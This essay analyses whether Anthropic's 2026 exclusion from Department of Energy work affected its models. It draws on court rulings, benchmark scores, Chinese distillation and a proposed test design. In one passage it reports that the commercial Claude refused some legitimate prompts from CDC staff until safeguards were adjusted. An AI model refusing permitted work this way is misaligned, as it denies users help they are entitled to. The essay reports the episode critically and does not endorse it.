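In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the new terms, and it refused.

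On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". Ma (2026) reported in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* that agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase out the technology. Hegseth also labelled the company a supply chain risk, a term the government normally keeps for firms linked to foreign adversaries.

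Economists call such an event a natural experiment. An outside decision changes one company's circumstances but not its rivals', and researchers then compare the companies almost as if they had arranged the change themselves. The comparison is stronger here because the government did not drop Anthropic for having weak models. At the 24 February meeting, Hegseth told the company that Claude had "exquisite capabilities".

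### What stopped at the Department of Energy

Anthropic had a lot of access to lose. NNSA had been testing its models for 22 months. Livermore staff could use Claude in research that included nuclear deterrence, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* (2025). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also had Claude, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*, published after the order.

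The clearest interruption was at NNSA. The district court found that in early March the agency told its teams to "pause work" it funded wherever they were using Anthropic's AI, and sent the company stop-work orders. The court did not list the projects, but the best-known candidates are the nuclear red teaming and the classifier that grew out of it.

DOE as a whole was slower. On 6 March, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson who said the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a separate agency that licenses civilian reactors, had already refused a request to authorise a Claude model.

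What happened at Livermore is less clear. The laboratory belongs to NNSA, so its scientists presumably had to pause any NNSA-funded work that used Claude. But neither Livermore nor DOE appears to have announced whether the laboratory closed its staff accounts, and DOE did not answer questions for FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) reported on 2 March that federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude. The next day, Berkeley Lab posted Van Every's *Anthropic/Claude Usage Update* (2026), which directed staff to the latest guidance.

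Anthropic sued on 9 March and named DOE and Secretary Wright among the defendants (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). On 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the president's order. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred the agencies from carrying out the ban in any form, but she delayed the injunction's effect for seven days. By 6 April federal workers who had lost Claude were learning that they could log in again (Swift, 2026, *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*).

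The ban therefore had legal force at DOE for about five weeks:

27 February to 2 April = 34 days

The injunction did not require anyone to use Claude, however. The Department of Energy could still leave Anthropic out for ordinary reasons, and Anthropic was missing from the department's list of Genesis partners in June, two months after the ban lost its force. The department gave no explanation. It may have removed the name in March and forgotten to restore it, or it may have wanted to keep the company out.

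On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that eight civilian agencies, including DOE, had unlawfully ordered an end to the use of Anthropic's products. She also noted that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its newest model, Mythos, "in an array of sensitive contexts". The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, which Lin attributed to her injunction. So the company kept some of its ties to the government throughout the dispute.

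A month later, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 against Anthropic in a parallel case about a different law. The decision allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from Defense Department work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026) explained in March that this law can apply to the whole federal government, but Huamani describes effects only at the Pentagon. The ruling could still matter at Livermore, which does research for the Pentagon as well as DOE.

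On 8 October, Wilkinson listed Anthropic among the companies contributing to the Genesis consortium. This is good evidence that DOE was working with Anthropic again, but weaker evidence that nuclear testing had restarted, which neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's access | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 February | Hegseth sets a deadline | Anthropic's staff start using an early Claude Mythos Preview |
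| 27 February | Trump orders agencies to stop using Claude | |
| Early March | NNSA issues stop-work orders | |
| 2 April | Injunction takes effect | |
| 7 April | | Anthropic publishes its report on Mythos Preview |
| June | DOE's partner list omits Anthropic | Anthropic introduces Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic | |
| 25 September | Appeals court rules for the Pentagon | |
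| 8 October | Anthropic pledges resources to Genesis | |
| 9 November | | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 |

Anthropic's exclusion from the Department of Energy lasted five weeks if only the legal ban counts, or about seven months if it ended with the October pledge. The nuclear testing may never have resumed.

### Anthropic's models beside OpenAI's

Anthropic's models did not get visibly worse in 2026. Five days after the injunction took effect, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos Preview, described a "striking leap" in the model's scores on many tests. But these scores don't show how the exclusion affected Anthropic, because its staff were already using an early version of the model three days before Trump's order.

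Later models are more informative. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on those models' system card, called Fable 5.1 "clearly the best AI model in the world for most tasks" at its release. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra soon challenged it. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), on 9 November Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169.

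Epoch AI has found that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, so the gap was worth roughly four months of progress:

5 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

Part of that gap reflects only Fable 5.2's later release. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied Fable 5.2. The two companies were alternating in the lead, as they might have done if Anthropic's work with DOE had continued uninterrupted.

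OpenAI had not pulled ahead by then, which suggests that access to the laboratories was not a large advantage for general models. A small advantage, or a large one confined to a few sciences, could easily have gone unnoticed.

The lawsuit also produced unusually good evidence of what a company learns from its secret government work. The district court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude and cannot change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. To update the model, the company has to train a new one and submit it for testing. Government customers do send feedback, but before the dispute Anthropic had received only praise for Claude's performance. Because Anthropic does not see the prompts, it would lose no training data if all of this use ended.

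Complaints from ordinary government users may be more useful. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some staff prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model suitable for the CDC's work. The agency had shown Anthropic where its safeguards got in the way of legitimate users, a kind of lesson the company could have missed at Livermore while access was uncertain.

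### Scores in chemistry, virology and nuclear science

A general index is a blunt instrument for this question. Suppose, as an invented example, that an index were the plain average of 40 tests and only one covered nuclear science. If a model lost 10 points on that test, its average would fall by:

10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 points

Epoch AI calculates its index in a more complicated way, but a weakness in one small field would be just as hard to see.

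System cards contain results closer to weapons-related science. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical work with viruses. A Hacker News commenter copied out some of the card's other scores in a thread titled *System Card*. Mythos 5 scored 90.1% in organic chemistry. On a biology test called BioMysteryBench, it solved 83.9% of the problems that people can solve and 46.1% of those that people find difficult.

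These are strong results from a company that had lost some of its access a few months earlier. They would help answer the question only if they could be compared with OpenAI's scores on the same tests, and the two companies often use different ones. For its most demanding biology tests, Anthropic asks models to design RNA sequences and to predict which altered viral shells will package DNA. OpenAI has used the 21 unpublished experimental results it collected from academics, and a score of 60% on one of these tests cannot be compared with 60% on another.

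Safeguards also make the newer models harder to evaluate. According to another comment in the Hacker News thread, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has classifiers that block high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks. When they detect one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A virology test of Fable 5 may therefore measure the older model's knowledge. Only approved organisations can use Mythos 5, so most outside scientists cannot check what the newer weights contain.

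Anthropic's risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons provide another possible comparison. The lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, covers models that could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic already treats several models, including Mythos 5.1, as having reached CB-1. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2.

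A threshold is too coarse to show the effect of losing access for a few months, because a model could improve a great deal, or not at all, and stay in the same category. The tests used to make the judgement may also be out of date. MCNAIR found that Anthropic's newest automated test for the higher level dated from May, and urged the company to develop new ones with outside experts and to commission independent assessments.

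Published evaluations cover nuclear science the least. The summary of risk findings in Anthropic's July card has headings for chemical and biological risks and for autonomy, but none for nuclear risks. No leading developer appears to publish scores on nuclear weapons knowledge, since the right answers would be secret. A public test of reactor physics or radiation damage in metals is possible, because most of that work is open, and it would be more useful here than another general ranking.

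### Chinese developers and distillation

DOE's contract templates exclude any company controlled by China, so Chinese developers are the clearest example of companies without access. Their best open models are some months behind the leading American ones, but some of their systems are excellent at mathematics. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) reported that Huawei and Xiaohongshu both announced perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

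A lag of a few months is small for companies with no access to DOE's data, experts or computers. American export controls also make it hard for them to buy advanced chips, which could explain the lag even if access to the national laboratories made no difference. However, performance in mathematics is a poor guide to performance in weapons-related science, because computers can check many mathematical answers.

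Americans and the Chinese companies' defenders disagree about how the companies stayed so close. One explanation is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

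An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. Nobody has published the figures that would settle how much it contributed, such as how much of a Chinese model's training data came from American models and how much worse the model would be without it.

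The answer affects what we can infer about access from the Chinese models. Suppose a fusion scientist at a national laboratory corrected an error in one of OpenAI's models, and the company trained the next version to get such problems right. A Chinese developer could then collect correct answers from that version without speaking to the scientist. Its model would seem to show that a company can do without the laboratories, even though the developer had benefited from their work indirectly.

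If the Chinese companies came close to OpenAI by training on its models' answers, OpenAI's access would have helped it, but its lead would have lasted only until a rival had collected enough answers. If they mostly rely on their own research, the fact that they are close to OpenAI is better evidence that access matters little.

Distillation should work less well for the most dangerous questions, because American developers try to stop their models from answering them. If distillation is the main reason for China's progress, Chinese models should be further behind in virology or nuclear science than in programming. Testers could look for this pattern, but it could also result from a shortage of training data or from Chinese developers removing dangerous material.

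The Chinese developers lack an agreement with DOE, but they may have some access to China's own nuclear weapons institutes, reactors and scientific archives. Outsiders would be unlikely to know if they did.

### What else changed in 2026

Anthropic's case has an advantage over the Chinese one as evidence, because the same company had access, lost it and got at least some of it back. But Anthropic kept what it had learned. It announced in August 2025, before the exclusion, that the nuclear classifier was running on Claude's traffic, and Trump's order did not remove the classifier. Anthropic's staff also remembered what NNSA had told them. If the first year of testing taught the company most of what it needed, a short break would have done it little harm, even if that year was very valuable.

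The break may also have been too short to affect a model. An expert's correction in March might enter training in May and reach the public in an August release, so a five-week pause could delay a few improvements without changing any score. In November, one month after its pledge to Genesis, Anthropic released a model that it had presumably developed during months of both reduced and restored access.

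OpenAI is an imperfect comparison for Anthropic because its circumstances also changed. Salem reported that within hours of Trump's order, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. According to FedScoop, the Treasury moved about 100 software engineers from Anthropic's products to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. A later gap between the companies could have come as much from OpenAI gaining users as from Anthropic losing them.

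The government also interfered with both companies' releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took the models down for everyone. The government lifted the restriction at the end of the month, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). At the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers that same month. Release dates in mid-2026 are therefore a bad measure of how fast either company was progressing.

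Financial changes could have affected the results in either direction. Anthropic told the district court that the full ban would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, and one partner had already switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. But the government's lawyers pointed out that the company's valuation had risen, and Anthropic was adding computing power under contracts far larger than anything it did for DOE. If more chips raised Claude's score by ten points and losing access lowered it by two, an outsider would see only an eight-point gain.

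Losing access to the Department of Energy may have hurt Anthropic's models, but the published results show no sign of it. The results are evidence against a large effect on general ability, though they provide very little information about reactor materials, plutonium science or virology.

### What a sound test would need

A sound test would use two exams, one on unclassified weapons-adjacent science and one on an unrelated field, such as programming. Examiners would give both to each company's models from before and after the change in access. If the companies had kept the old weights, examiners could test the old and new models on the same day, so that nobody could train on the questions in between.

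All the scores in this example are invented. Company A loses access and company B keeps it.

| Company and exam | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, reactor materials | 54 | 62 | +8 |
| A, programming | 60 | 72 | +12 |
| B, reactor materials | 50 | 64 | +14 |
| B, programming | 60 | 70 | +10 |

Someone who looked only at the latest reactor scores would find A two points behind B:

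62 − 64 = −2

That comparison ignores A's earlier lead of four points. Comparing the changes gives a larger difference:

8 − 14 = −6

But A was also improving faster than B in general, as the programming scores show, perhaps because it had bought more chips. Subtracting each company's gain in programming from its gain in reactor materials gives:

(8 − 12) − (14 − 10) = −8

The last figure is the best estimate of what A lost, but it is accurate only if the gap between the two fields would have moved in the same way at both companies without the change in access. If B had decided to concentrate on physics that year for unrelated reasons, the effect of that decision would be wrongly attributed to its access.

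The exams would also have to be long. With 200 questions in each exam, chance alone gives every score near 50% a standard error of about 3.5 points. The estimate combines eight scores, so its standard error is much larger:

√(8 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) = 0.10, or 10 points

Random variation would hide an effect of eight points. With 1,250 questions in each exam, the standard error would fall to four points, half the size of the effect. Using the same questions for every model would reduce the number of questions needed, because an unusually hard question would lower every model's score.

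More questions cannot solve the problem of having only two companies. If access made no difference, B would still improve more than A about half the time. DOE could deal with this by choosing at random who gets a new dataset first. Eight American developers already have some part in the Genesis Mission or a history with it: Anthropic, Arcee, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Reflection and xAI. Suppose DOE gave four of them the data a year before the others. There are 70 ways to choose four companies from eight, so if the data were worthless, the chance that those four would show the four largest gains is:

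1 ÷ 70 ≈ 1.4%

The companies would have to agree to train on the data and to report how they used it, because a company that ignored the files would make the data look worthless. The examiners would also need supervised access to versions of the models without biological or nuclear filters, so that they measured knowledge rather than refusals. They would have to wait until each company had trained at least one new model.

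Scientists at the national laboratories are the obvious people to write the questions, but they should not be the ones who advise the companies. Otherwise, a partner's model might do well only because it had learned the question writers' habits. NNSA could add a classified section, run on a secure computer, and publish only the average difference between the two groups, if reviewers decided that this figure revealed nothing classified.

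The government may already have a chance to give such an exam. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary security reviews of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to AP. Reviewers could give every developer's model the same science questions during that time. Randomly allocating data would be harder, because DOE would have to make some partners wait.
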